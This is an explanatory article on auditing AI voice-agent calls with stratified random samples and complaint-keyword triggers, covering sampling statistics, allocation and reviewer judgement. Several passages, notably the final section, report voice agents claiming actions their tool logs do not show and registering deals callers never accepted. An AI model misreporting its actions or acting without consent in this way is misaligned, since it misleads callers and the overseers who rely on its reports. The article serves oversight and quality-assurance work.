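# Auditing AI phone calls by stratified sample, with complaint keywords that route calls to people

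## Why automated calls are audited by sample

A voice agent is an AI system that holds phone conversations and can act in company systems, for example by booking an appointment or refunding a payment. Companies and public bodies use them for calls that keypad menus or human operators once handled. According to *VISAGENT* (2026), callers to China's 114 hotline make requests in their own words, and the system passes each request to either an agent for that service or a general conversational model.

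A company whose voice agent takes thousands of calls a day will rarely find it worthwhile to pay people to listen to them all. It can instead combine a stratified audit sample with a complaint trigger. To draw the sample, the company sorts each day's calls into groups (strata), such as refund calls, and picks calls at random from each group with known probabilities. Human reviewers check those calls against a form. The complaint trigger is a rule that flags a call and sends it to a person when listed words or phrases, or a classifier, indicate a complaint. The case for this arrangement is mostly arithmetic, and it depends on the average error doing little harm.

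### What happens on a call, and what it leaves behind

*VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test that compares voice agents on simulated calls, distinguishes two designs. A cascade chains three models: speech recognition turns the caller's speech into text, a large language model works out what to do and what to reply, and a text-to-speech model voices the reply. A speech-to-speech system centres on one model that takes in and produces audio. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes systems that divide the work differently, with a fast front end that keeps the conversation going while a more capable back end plans and makes tool calls. The system acts through these tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to other software, such as "look up this order" or "cancel this booking".

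An automated call runs as a loop, which *MTVA-Bench* (2026) describes for its simulated calls. After the agent greets the caller, the caller speaks and the agent responds with speech, tool calls or both. Each tool returns a result, and the agent may chain up to ten tool calls before the caller speaks again. The call ends when a call-ending tool succeeds, the caller has finished, or the caller has taken thirty turns.

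*Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (2026) describes a concrete design. Twilio, a telephony service, carries the call, Google's speech recognition transcribes it, and small programs on Google's cloud carry out banking operations on a database. Callers can reach a live employee, and after the call the system writes a summary for monitoring, compliance and quality assurance.

Errors can occur at each of these steps, starting with recognizing what the caller says. The banking system's designers chose a recognition model built for 8 kHz telephone audio because others transcribed phone calls less accurately and more slowly. Removing the transcription step does not eliminate errors. *From Text to Voice* (2026) converted the requests in a benchmark of tool-calling tasks from text to speech. Scores fell by 1.8 points for Qwen3-Omni and by 4.8 points for GPT-Realtime-1.5, which both take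 in audio directly.

An automated call leaves a set of records. Sharma (2026), in *Voice Agent Call Review Triage Runbook*, lists the ones a reviewer needs: a call ID that links them, the version of the agent that took the call, the transcript, the audio and, if the agent took actions, a trace of the tools it used. Sharma's company, Hamming, sells call-review software, but the list is sensible. The transcript normally comes from speech recognition and so contains its mistakes. In a speech-to-speech system, a separate process produces the transcript, which may also differ from what the model responded to.

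People used to reviewing human operators tend to give the tool log too little attention. An agent can tell a caller "I've booked that for you" in a pleasant voice without having booked anything. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) includes a judging task that asks whether the agent claimed an action it did not perform. The task uses the agent's instructions, the conversation and the tool-call log; the recording alone would not be enough to answer the question.

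### How call centres came to review a few percent

Companies listened in on calls long before voice agents existed. Time's *The Girl from B.E.L.L* quoted Senator Edward V. Long of Missouri as saying that the telephone company AT&T monitored 36 million calls during 1965. Papers of a US Senate hearing include an October 1966 letter from AT&T about a change to its "service observing" policy in Boston. *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traced the monitoring of office work further back, to the spread of factory methods into clerical work, with keystroke counters on typewriters in the early 1900s.

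The economic argument for sampling also comes from manufacturing. According to an inspection manual from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, inspecting a sample is usually more economical than inspecting every unit. Monitoring phone calls live also had a practical limit. RTI International, a research institute, explains that a person monitoring telephone survey interviewers live hears only a snapshot, and loses time on busy signals and on searching for a conversation worth hearing.

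Recording removed that limit without adding any reviewers, so most centres hold far more recorded calls than anyone will ever hear. In ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026), a survey of 207 managers, 96% used call recording, and 72% of those recorded every call. In the company's survey of 215 British managers, *The 2026 UK Contact Centre Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026), the corresponding figures were 96% and 67%. A software vendor sponsored the relevant chapter of each guide.

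The best-documented figure for the share of calls that people review comes from emergency services. *LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025), a study done with Nashville's 911 centre, reports that staff there manually review 3.32% of calls, or about 2,000 to 2,300 a month, spending an average of 11.5 minutes on each. It also reports that the share is often below 10% across the United States. Since May 2026, the Ohio Administrative Code's *Quality Assurance (QA)/Quality Improvement (QI)* (2026) has required dispatch centres to review at least 2% of the calls in which the call-taker gave, or should have given, medical instructions before help arrived. The reviewed calls must come from all shifts.

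Commercial figures are less well supported but similar. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) puts manual review at typically less than 5% of interactions. Gartner's *Evaluate 100% of Service Interactions With Auto QA* gives 2% to 5%, on a page that promotes a report and states no method. *The Quality Intelligence Revolution*, in which the vendor Webex argues for software that covers every interaction, gives 2% to 3%, and often under 1% in the company's own deployments. Practitioners in Call Centre Helper's *Determining the Right Number of Calls Analysed* use quotas instead, commonly 4 to 8 calls per operator per month. If an operator takes 500 calls a month, as a worked example in *Call Center QA Sampling* by the vendor Voxjar assumes, that quota covers between 0.8% and 1.6% of calls.

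The quota made sense because call reviews were mainly used to assess and coach individual operators. In ContactBabel's American survey, 65% of managers called their quality reviews very effective for evaluating operators and their training needs, but only 35% called them very effective for improving the customer's experience. A voice agent answers every call with the same configuration, so a wrong line in its instructions can cause the same error on every call where that line applies. Two hundred reviews split among forty operators give only five each, too few to learn much about any of them, but all two hundred would be about the same system if one voice agent took the calls.

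Automation also lowers the share of decisions that people review. In *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, Matthew Arthurs imagines an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while its review team stays the same size, so a team that used to check one decision in ten would check one in fifty. Arthurs sees this as a weakening of control, and he is partly right, because the chance that the team reviews any particular bad decision falls by four fifths. But the same 100 reviews would measure the error rate about as well as before, because the quality of an estimate depends mainly on how many cases the team reviews.

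### What it would cost to review everything

An invented company's voice agent handles 10,000 calls a day, and 360 of them (3.6%) contain an agent error, meaning a fault that the review form counts, such as wrong information or a wrong action. The company doesn't know this figure and has to estimate it. A review takes 10 minutes, a little under the Nashville average and at the low end of the 10 to 15 minutes that a Virginia sheriff's office gives in Urgent Communications' *Need for PSAP quality-assurance processes will rise with NG-911*. Reviewers cost $30 an hour and have six productive hours a day. Counting only productive time, each review costs $5. An error causes an average loss of $20. The company audits 200 calls a day, a sampling fraction of 2%.

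| Invented example, per day | Review every call | Audit 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 1,667 hours | 33 hours |
| Reviewers needed | about 278 | about 6 |
| Cost of review | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent errors among the reviewed calls | 360 | about 7 |
| Loss from those errors | $7,200 | about $144 |

Full review would cost $50,000 a day to go after $7,200 of losses. The comparison generalises into a break-even rule. Write *p* for the error rate, *L* for the average loss per error, *r* for the chance that a review both catches an error and leads to its repair, and *c* for the cost of one review. Reviewing one more call then saves *p* × *L* × *r* on average, and reviewing every call pays only if

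$$p \times L \times r > c.$$

In the invented company, the left side is at most 0.036 × $20 × 1 = $0.72, while a review costs $5. Even if reviewers caught every error and every error could be repaired, *L* would have to exceed $5 ÷ 0.036, or about $139, for full review to pay for itself at the same error rate. If the loss stayed at $20, the agent would have to get more than a quarter of its calls wrong. If only half the errors were repaired, the threshold for *L* would rise to about $278.

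This is a version of a rule that the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave for factories in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes a tipping point, which is the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. The manufacturer should inspect every piece if the fraction of defective pieces is above that point, and none if it is below. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the rule's assumptions, two of which don't hold for phone calls. Deming's manufacturer tests the final product before it leaves, and that test reveals any bad part that was missed earlier. A call has no final test, and a caller who got a wrong answer may never find out. The manufacturer also has spare parts to replace the bad ones, but a company cannot always replace a conversation that a caller has already acted on. Because of these differences, the rule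 for calls includes the factor *r*, which the factory version doesn't have.

Deming opposed using samples to accept or reject shipments because he thought it wasted money and guaranteed that some customers would get a defective product. His objection doesn't apply to auditing 2% of calls, because the calls are over by the time a reviewer hears them and the audit doesn't accept or reject anything. The audit also provides the value of *p* that the rule requires. SPC for Excel takes *p* from a control chart, which plots the defective fraction of incoming parts over time. For calls, *p* comes from the audit sample.

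*L* is the weak number in the rule because a few expensive errors can change it greatly. An average of $20 describes a company whose errors are nearly all small. If one error in a hundred cost $12,000 and the rest still cost $20, the average would be about $140, and reviewing every call would just become worthwhile because of three or four calls a day. The company would do better to apply the rule separately to each kind of call. In *The human-in-the-loop (HITL) pattern for voice agents*, a guide from the voice-software vendor LiveKit, Hall (2026) lets an agent handle a $50 billing question alone but wants a person involved in a $5,000 refund. At the invented error rate, and with the full $5,000 at stake, a $5 review of such a refund would save up to $180 on average, provided it happened before the money was sent.

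Hall's guide would not require human approval for high-volume actions that are low in risk and fully reversible. Auditing by sample depends on the same two conditions, low severity and recoverability. Low severity means that a typical error does little harm to the caller or the company, which keeps *L* small. Recoverability is how fully an error can still be corrected when someone finds it, from completely to not at all. When recoverability is high, it is tolerable to learn of an error the next day.

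The cost of checking a call can also change. On the invented figures, any check that costs less than 72 cents a call could pay for itself if it is accurate enough. This is a large part of the appeal of an automatic judge, a language model that scores calls against the review form.

### Why the sample and the trigger cannot stand in for each other

The audit sample also fails the break-even rule. It costs the invented company $1,000 a day and finds about seven errors, together worth $144. The reason to run it is to estimate the error rate, not to rescue callers. Seven errors in 200 randomly drawn calls suggest a rate of 3.5%, or roughly 350 bad calls among the day's 10,000. The company can use that estimate to tell whether a new version of the agent is worse than the old one, or whether the agent should be taking refund calls.

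About 353 of the 360 callers who encountered an error are outside the sample. Enlarging the sample to 1,000 calls would require about 28 reviewers and still miss nine in ten errors. The reviews also take place after the call, when the caller may already have acted on what the agent said.

Matching complaint keywords costs almost nothing per call, so the software can check all 10,000 calls, and it can do so while the caller is still on the line. The trigger also draws on the caller's own knowledge that the call is going badly, which no reviewer has. Hall's guide lists frustration, escalating language, repeated failures and an outright request for a person as reasons to bring one in.

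Flagged calls are a poor measure of how often the agent errs. A caller who gets the wrong deadline for a form may say thank you and hang up without using a complaint word. Another may be furious about a fee that the agent quoted correctly, and the trigger rightly sends that call to a person even though the agent made no error. If the number of flagged calls doubles in a week, it could mean that the agent got worse, the company raised its prices, or an employee added a phrase to the keyword list. Selecting calls by complaint keywords is a much stronger filter than selecting them by time of day, and *Using Statistical Sampling for Monitoring Call Centre Quality*, by the consultancy Select Statistics, warns that even picking calls only from office hours can bias the result, because people who phone at other times may want different things.

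Much of the criticism of random review confuses finding bad calls with measuring the quality of calls overall. ContactBabel says a small random sample is unlikely to show the best or the worst calls. Sharma compares picking 20 recordings at random to a lottery, and would spend most of the reviewers' time on calls that look risky, leaving 5% to 10% of reviews for random calls. This is sound advice for finding bad calls, but it would leave the invented company with 10 to 20 random reviews a day, which would contain less than one error on average. The company would know a lot about its worst-looking calls but would need weeks to notice that its ordinary calls had got worse.

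## How the daily sample is drawn

A review of 200 calls can measure a day's 10,000 only if the 200 are chosen at random. In *Boundaries of Statistical Inference*, which the Deming Institute posted online in 2020, Deming discusses a buyer who judges a container of apples by its top layer. This works only if the apples are well mixed, and the grocer may have put the best ones on top. A statistician uses random numbers to pick the apples, so that each has a known chance of selection. Reviewing the last 200 calls of the day, or the 200 shortest, would be like judging the apples by the top layer. Reviewers with a quota have a reason to choose the shortest calls, because they can finish them sooner.

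Because the invented company draws its 200 reviewed calls at random, seven errors among them give a reasonable estimate of 350 bad calls in the day's 10,000. Without a random draw, the reviews would prove very little. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, a study of how to audit language models' answers, give a formula for what the checked cases establish by themselves. By that formula, the seven errors establish only that between 7 and 9,807 of the day's calls were bad, because each of the 9,800 unreviewed calls could have been good or bad.

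### Listing the calls and choosing the unit

The daily sample is drawn from a list of calls, which statisticians call the sampling frame. A call that isn't on the list can't be sampled. The telephone carrier's log is a better source for the list than the folder of recordings, because many centres don't record every call. The log also includes calls that dropped after ten seconds. Dropped and unrecorded calls may well be worse than average, because a caller who has had to repeat an address three times may hang up.

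The draw will eventually select a call that nobody can review because the recording and transcript are missing. Reviewers should mark it as unreviewable and leave it in the sample. Replacing it with the next call on the list would in effect remove unrecorded calls from the frame. Suppose that 6 of the invented company's 200 calls have no usable record and that reviewers find errors in 7 of the other 194. The sample's error rate is then between 3.5%, if all six missing calls were fine, and 6.5%, if all six were bad. Reporting 7 out of 194, or 3.6%, assumes that the missing calls had the same error rate as the rest, which is a poor assumption if the crash that lost the recording also cut off the caller.

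The company also has to decide whether to sample whole calls, single turns of conversation, or customer cases, meaning all the contact a customer has about one matter. The call is usually the best compromise. Sampling turns would spread the reviews over more calls, but a reviewer can rarely judge a turn without hearing what came before it, so a turn would take nearly as long to review as a call. Reviewing cases would expose faults that no single call reveals, such as a refund that the agent promised on Monday and denied on Thursday, but a case can stay open for weeks, which makes it awkward for a daily audit.

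Whether the company measures errors per call or per turn, it should state the unit next to the result, because a supplier who wants to look good will prefer the per-turn figure. If calls average 12 turns and each bad call has one bad turn, an error rate of 3.6% of calls is 0.3% of turns.

### Choosing the strata

Cochran's standard textbook, *Sampling Techniques* (1977), defines strata as non-overlapping groups that together make up the whole population. To get the full benefit of stratifying, the sampler must also know the size of each group. The company must therefore define strata using information it has before anyone reviews a call. The phone system and the agent's logs normally provide the call type, the language, the agent's version and the actions it took. Flagged calls can form their own stratum, and if an automatic judge has scored the calls, the company can also group them by score.

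Because calls are sorted by the actions in the tool log, a call in which the agent promises a refund but never issues one is grouped with the information calls. The stratum that looks safest will therefore contain some of the errors the company most wants to know about, so it needs a decent number of reviews.

Reviewers will also find calls in the wrong stratum, because the software that labels call types makes mistakes. The company should correct the label in its records but leave the call in its original stratum when calculating the day's error rate. The call was drawn at that stratum's sampling rate, so moving it would give it the wrong weight.

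A sampler can easily create too many strata. Four call types, three languages, two agent versions and a yes-or-no for "took an action" make 48 combinations, which leaves about four reviews for each. A sampling guide from the road-safety project DaCoTA recommends no more than six to ten strata for a precise overall estimate, because further divisions add very little. It recommends more for separate estimates of parts of the population. The invented company uses four, by call type. In the week after releasing a new version of the agent, the company would be sensible to add a stratum for that version's calls.

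The draw within each stratum still has to be random, because strata can only correct for differences that appear in the call data. The differences Select Statistics warns about, between office-hours callers and others, normally don't appear there. A random draw accounts for them even if nobody knows about them.

### Dividing the 200 reviews

The best way to divide the reviews depends on how the company will combine them. Write $N_h$ for the number of calls in stratum *h*, $N$ for the day's total, $n_h$ for the number of reviews in the stratum and $\hat p_h$ for the share of those reviews that found an error. The stratified estimate of the day's error rate is

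$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h .$$

Each stratum's result counts in proportion to its share of the day's calls, however many reviews it received. The variance of the estimate, as Cochran derives it, is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 \left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_h^2}{n_h},$$

and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate that is due to chance in the draw. $S_h^2$ is the variance within the stratum. For a yes-or-no outcome such as "contains an error", it is very nearly $p_h(1-p_h)$, where $p_h$ is the stratum's true error rate. The middle factor is a correction for having sampled part of a finite list. With a sampling fraction of 2%, it lowers the standard error by only about 1%, so the figures below leave it out.

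Only the variation within strata appears in the formula. In a simple random sample, the day's estimate can be too high because the draw happened to include many refund calls. Stratifying removes that source of error, because the company decides in advance how many refund calls the reviewers will hear.

Proportional allocation is the simplest way to divide the reviews. A stratum with 10% of the calls gets 10% of the reviews. Every call then has the same chance of selection, so the plain average of the 200 reviews equals the stratified estimate.

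The statistician Jerzy Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, showed that another division gives a smaller variance for the same number of reviews. It makes each stratum's share proportional to its size multiplied by its spread:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_k N_k S_k}.$$

Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe a bitter dispute over who first found some of the basic results in sampling theory, but they credit Neyman's paper with turning the mathematics into workable plans for large surveys. The formula takes into account how much results vary within a stratum. A few reviews are enough to show that nearly all the calls in a stratum are fine, but if a fifth of them are bad, the results vary much more from one draw to the next and extra reviews are more useful.

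In the invented example, the strata differ in both size and error rate:

| Stratum (invented example) | Calls | Error rate | Errors | Proportional reviews | Neyman reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 120 | 75 |
| Bookings | 2,500 | 4% | 100 | 50 | 62 |
| Refunds | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 20 | 38 |
| Other | 500 | 20% | 100 | 10 | 25 |
| All calls | 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 | 200 | 200 |
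| Standard error | | | | 1.28 points | 1.12 points |

A simple random sample of 200 has a standard error of 1.32 percentage points, so proportional allocation barely helps. Neyman allocation helps more, because it moves 45 reviews away from the information calls. A simple random sample would need about 276 reviews to match its precision, so Neyman allocation saves the company $380 a day in reviewers' time. But the 95% margin around the day's estimate only shrinks from about 2.6 points to 2.2, which is still wide for an error rate of 3.6%.

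Stratification can help far more than this in other settings. Cochran's example estimates the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. The standard error, in thousands of people, is 2,365 with a simple random sample. With two strata, one for the 16 largest cities and one for the rest, it falls to 1,372 under proportional allocation and to 1,044 with 12 cities from each stratum. A few very large cities caused most of the variation, and sorting by size isolated them. Sorting calls by type doesn't isolate the errors in the same way, because four in five calls in the worst stratum are fine and the largest stratum still has 60 bad ones.

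DaCoTA gives two rules of thumb for estimating proportions such as an error rate. First, stratifying gains little over simple random sampling unless the rates differ greatly between strata. With three equal strata at 40%, 50% and 60%, it improves precision (measured by the variance) by 3%, and with strata at 10%, 50% and 90%, by 74%. The invented company gains about 7% from proportional allocation. Second, Neyman allocation hardly improves on proportional allocation when all the rates lie between 10% and 90%. It makes a visible difference here because information calls and bookings have rates of 1% and 4%, well below that range.

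Tests on language models also show modest gains. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared ways of dividing a labelling budget on a benchmark of exam questions. Compared with uniform random sampling, proportional allocation cut the mean squared error by about 9%. Approximate Neyman allocation cut it by about 16%, which makes the typical error about 8% smaller. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) studied human review alongside an automatic judge and found that varying the sampling rate by stratum saved up to 12.9% of the human reviews. The saving was greatest when the judge predicted human ratings well in one stratum and badly in the other.

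Guaranteed coverage of the small strata is often a better reason to stratify. Cochran lists this reason first, saying that if the sampler wants results of known precision for a part of the population, that part should be treated as a population in its own right. He lists higher precision for the whole population fourth. A simple random sample of 200 calls would include ten "other" calls on average, but four or fewer on about one day in forty. On more than a third of days, it would include no calls from a stratum with 50 calls a day, such as refunds above $1,000. With a quota, reviewers will hear some of those calls every day.

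The estimated rate for "other" calls is imprecise even when the sample is guaranteed to include them. If the true rate is 20%, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points with 10 reviews and 8 points with 25. The company would have to pool a week of Neyman samples, or 175 reviews, to reduce it to 3 points.

Calls in some strata may also take longer to review than calls in others. Cochran shows that when total reviewing time is fixed, each stratum's share of the sample should be proportional to its size times its spread, divided by the square root of the time one review takes. If refund calls took four times as long to review as other calls, their stratum would get half as many reviews, relative to the other strata, as under the plain Neyman formula.

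### When the error rates are unknown

Neyman's formula requires each stratum's spread, which depends on the stratum's error rate. The company doesn't know the error rates, which is why it runs the audit. Neyman suggested estimating the spreads in a preliminary enquiry, and Warsaw's Institute for Social Problems did this to adjust the sample size for each stratum in a survey of Polish workers. Neyman also warned that a wrong adjustment can give worse results than proportional allocation, which he generally recommended when the sampler knows little in advance.

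His warning would apply if a manager at the invented company decided that information calls were safe and gave them 20 reviews, with 60 for each of the other strata. The standard error would rise to 1.55 points, which is worse than if the sample ignored the strata. Information calls make up 60% of the day's calls, so an imprecise estimate for them makes the overall estimate less precise.

The spread within each stratum is usually estimated from a pilot sample. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, describes a procedure in which the evaluator runs every question a few times, estimates how much the results vary, and then allocates the remaining runs by Neyman's formula. This simple version fails when errors are rare. If the true error rate for information calls is 1%, ten pilot reviews will find no errors about nine times out of ten. The estimated spread is then zero,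 so the stratum gets none of the remaining reviews.

Choi and colleagues avoid this by smoothing the pilot results. Their auditors check ten cases in each stratum, and if *x* of the ten contain an error, the smoothed rate is

$$\tilde p = \frac{x+\tfrac12}{10+1}.$$

A clean pilot therefore gives a rate of 4.5% instead of zero, and the stratum keeps a share of the second-stage reviews. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses two other safeguards, a floor on the estimated variance and a minimum number of labels in every stratum. The minimum should be at least two, because Cochran's formula for estimating variance from a sample doesn't work with one. A company that wants to monitor every kind of call will set it higher, perhaps at ten. Even then, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), which sets its quotas from automatic scores without a pilot, found that its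 rule could give too few labels to a stratum that still contributed much of the uncertainty.

The formula can also call for more reviews than a stratum has calls. DaCoTA gives the example of a survey of shipping companies where the ideal sample from the largest firms is 93, but there are only 60 such firms. The survey then takes all 60 and divides the remaining places among the other strata. For the same reason, reviewers may well have to check all of a voice agent's rarest and riskiest calls.

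After the second stage, Choi and colleagues don't simply average all the reviews in a stratum, because that would bias the result. A stratum with a lucky pilot gets few further reviews, so its luck carries a lot of weight in the average. An unlucky pilot brings many more reviews, which dilute the bad luck. Plain averages would therefore tend to understate a low error rate. The unbiased estimate treats the two stages separately:

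$$\hat p_h = \frac{x_h + (N_h-m_h)\,\hat p_{2h}}{N_h}.$$

Here $m_h$ is the number of pilot reviews, $x_h$ is the number of errors among them, and $\hat p_{2h}$ is the error rate in the second-stage sample. The second-stage calls represent every call in the stratum except the pilot calls, which represent only themselves.

Choi and colleagues tested their sampling methods on answers whose correctness they already knew. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 answered 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, 80.54% of them correctly. The researchers grouped the answers into strata by the model's stated confidence. They then simulated 5,000 audits for each combination of budget and allocation rule, revealing only the sampled answers to the estimator each time. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points when every stratum got an equal share, 2.46 points with proportional allocation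 and 2.41 points with Neyman allocation based on the true spreads. A real auditor doesn't know the true spreads and would have to estimate them from a pilot, which on these data could improve on proportional allocation by about 0.05 points at best.

These numbers don't carry over directly to phone calls, because multiple-choice answers are clearly right or wrong and the model's error rate was more than five times that of the invented voice agent. Equal shares did poorly there because most of the answers fell into a few confidence bands, so many labels went to bands that hardly affected the total. In the invented company, where the small strata contain most of the errors, 50 reviews per stratum would give a standard error of 1.21 points, slightly lower than under proportional allocation.

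The two-stage design has another drawback when run daily. Ten pilot calls in each of the invented company's four strata use 40 of the 200 reviews, and those 40 count for almost nothing in the final estimate. The ten pilot information calls, for example, represent only themselves among 6,000. Suppose the pilots find the most typical results, which are no errors in information calls or bookings, one in refunds and two in other calls. The remaining 160 reviews then split 86, 36, 24 and 14, and the standard error is about 1.3 points, which only matches that of a simple random sample despite the extra work.

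It is better to learn the error rates from earlier days. Two weeks of proportional sampling would give the invented company 1,680 reviewed information calls, 700 bookings, 280 refunds and 140 other calls, with around 17 errors in the first group and 28 in each of the others. It could smooth those rates, apply the minimum quotas and fix the allocation before the next day's draw. All 200 of that day's reviews would then count fully. The ordinary stratified estimate would be unbiased even if the old rates were somewhat wrong, though it would then be a little less precise. A new version of the agent may need a pilot of its own, because the old error rates are weak evidence of how often it will make errors.

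### Drawing the calls and weighting the results

The draw takes a computer less than a second. The company closes the day's list of calls, sorts it by call ID and has a random number generator pick the required number from each stratum. The generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed, list and program always produce the same sample. Choi and colleagues published their seed, 20260807, so that others could repeat their simulations.

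Recording the seed also lets an outsider check that nobody replaced an embarrassing call with a harmless one. The call centre should fix the seed before the list closes, since otherwise an employee could try several seeds and keep the most flattering sample. It should also save the list, because repeating the draw will give different calls if someone has since deleted or relabelled any.

Reviewers don't always finish the day's sample. If they start with the refunds and run out of time before the information calls, the estimate will be missing its largest stratum. Kadane addressed this problem in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, while planning an audit of a government database. He showed that the sampler can order the reviews so that, wherever the work stops, the completed part has the lowest variance possible for its cost. A company can approximate this by always taking the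 next call from the stratum where one more review would reduce the variance most, so that stopping early only makes the estimate less precise.

The results then need weights. Suppose that one day's Neyman sample contains one error in 75 information calls, two in 62 bookings, four in 38 refunds and five in 25 other calls. That makes 12 errors in 200 reviews, or 6%, and a dashboard that showed this figure would exaggerate the problem badly, because the company deliberately reviewed more of the risky calls. The stratified estimate is

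$$0.60\times\tfrac{1}{75} + 0.25\times\tfrac{2}{62} + 0.10\times\tfrac{4}{38} + 0.05\times\tfrac{5}{25} \approx 3.7\%,$$

with an estimated standard error of about 1.2 points.

The weights also determine how much each reviewed call affects the estimate. Each reviewed information call represents 80 calls, while each reviewed call in the "other" stratum represents 20. One more error among the information calls would raise the day's estimate by 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 points for one more in the "other" stratum. A reviewer's mistake on an information call therefore affects the estimate four times as much as a mistake on a call in the "other" stratum.

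### Repeat callers

Some customers call several times a day, and their calls are not independent. If the agent has entered a booking under the wrong date, the customer may call four times about it and get a wrong answer each time. This does little damage to the audit if the company draws individual calls, because the standard error formula relies on the random draw and doesn't require the calls to be independent. With a sampling fraction of 2%, any two particular calls have only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of both entering the sample.

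The sample is less reliable if the company draws customers and reviews all their calls, or picks a random hour and reviews every call in it. Neyman argued against such large units because values within a group tend to resemble each other. He compared the choice to betting £100 on an even chance. The result of a single £100 bet is unpredictable, but someone who splits the money into a hundred separate bets can be fairly sure of not winning or losing more than £15 or £20. He likewise considered 3,000 small units much safer than 30 large ones.

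For customers who each made *m* calls, the variance grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same customer's calls. With four calls per customer and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so 200 reviews would give only as precise an estimate as 80 separately drawn calls.

A sample of calls also over-represents frequent callers, which distorts any statement about customers. Someone who calls five times has about a 10% chance of appearing in a 2% sample, while someone who calls once has a 2% chance. If errors cause people to call back, the customers in the sample will have had worse experiences than customers in general. The company can still correctly report that 3.6% of calls contained an error, but to report the share of customers who encountered one, it would have to allow for how often each sampled customer called and check that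 customer's other calls.

### Faults too rare for the sample

A simple random sample of 200 calls can miss a serious fault completely. If a fault such as a refund to the wrong account occurs at a true rate of *p*, the chance of finding no cases in the sample is $(1-p)^{200}$, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. A sample with no cases is therefore compatible with a rate of 1.5%, or 150 such calls a day.

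This is the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on an event's rate at roughly 3/*n* when *n* cases contain no event. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule is easy to misuse in a stratified sample. If no stratum of the Neyman sample contained an error, the limits would be 4% for information calls, 4.8% for bookings, 7.9% for refunds and about 12% for the rest. Weighting and adding them gives 5% for the whole day, which is far too pessimistic because it assumes that all four error rates are at their upper limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism builds up in this way when such limits are combined.

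A fault that occurs in one call in a thousand affects ten of the invented company's callers a day. A simple random sample of 200 calls has an 18% chance of including at least one of those ten. The company would need 15 days of samples for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and by then about 150 callers would have experienced it.

Neyman allocation can raise or lower these odds. If all ten faulty calls are refunds, the chance of catching at least one rises from 18% under proportional allocation to 32%, because reviewers hear 38 refund calls instead of 20. If all ten are information calls, the chance falls to 12%. Voxjar points out that stratified samples can find more compliance failures than simple random ones, but only for risks the company already suspects. A company worried about unknown faults in ordinary calls therefore has a reason to stay closer to proportional allocation,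 even though its estimate of the daily error rate will be slightly less precise.

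## How a reviewer judges a sampled call

Reviewers receive 200 sampled call IDs a day and decide whether each call contains an agent error. If their decisions are wrong, no choice of strata or weights can make up for it.

### One refund call

One of the invented company's sampled refund calls lasts four minutes. A customer has returned a faulty $80 lamp and wants a refund for both the lamp and the courier she paid to collect it. In the transcript, she says the courier charged fifteen dollars. The agent tells her that it has refunded the fifteen dollars and the price of the lamp, and she thanks it and hangs up. A reviewer who reads only the transcript will find nothing wrong.

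In the recording, the customer says "fifty", but speech recognition transcribed it as "fifteen". The agent worked from that text, so its reply and its refund both match the transcript. The customer probably misheard the agent's "fifteen" as the "fifty" she expected.

The agent also made an error that does not appear in the transcript or the recording. Its action log shows one refund, for $15, and no attempt to refund the $80. The reviewer then checks the company's policy, which allows a full refund for faulty goods and up to $60 for return shipping. The company therefore owed the customer $130 and paid her $15. The reviewer marks the call as containing an agent error, and the call counts once in the day's estimate despite its two errors, because the company measures errors per call.

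Software can check the outcome of a simulated call. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) compares the database at the end of each call with the state it should be in, and any missing or extra change fails the call. Nobody has written down the correct final state for a real call, so the reviewer has to work it out from what the caller wanted and what the policy allows.

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of fault. In its test, three voice agents negotiated freight rates with a program that played telephone-quality recordings of one speaker. In one line, the caller says "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". Two of the agents relied on a separate speech recogniser, which dropped the "five hundred" in 20 of 26 calls.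 Twelve of these agents' replies showed which amount they had registered, and in 11 it was 18,000. The third agent, GPT-Live, takes in audio directly and got the amount right in all seven replies that showed it. But in 61 of its 77 calls, it stated at least one non-cash extra, such as priority on the next route, that its tool had never recorded. The other two did this in 16 and 20 calls. GPT-Live can keep talking while it waits for a tool, which may explain the difference.

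A transcript can also contain words that the caller never heard. In one call from the interruption test, the agent had just begun an offer of sixteen thousand and something when the caller said "ok" over it, as people do to show that they are listening. The agent stopped talking and registered a deal at 16,500 pesos, although the caller had asked for 18,000. The conversation log contained the agent's whole message, ending with a question about whether they had a deal, followed by the caller's "Ok", so anyone reading it would think he had agreed. In the test's 45 calls, the agents registered 35 deals, 13 of them without the caller's acceptance.

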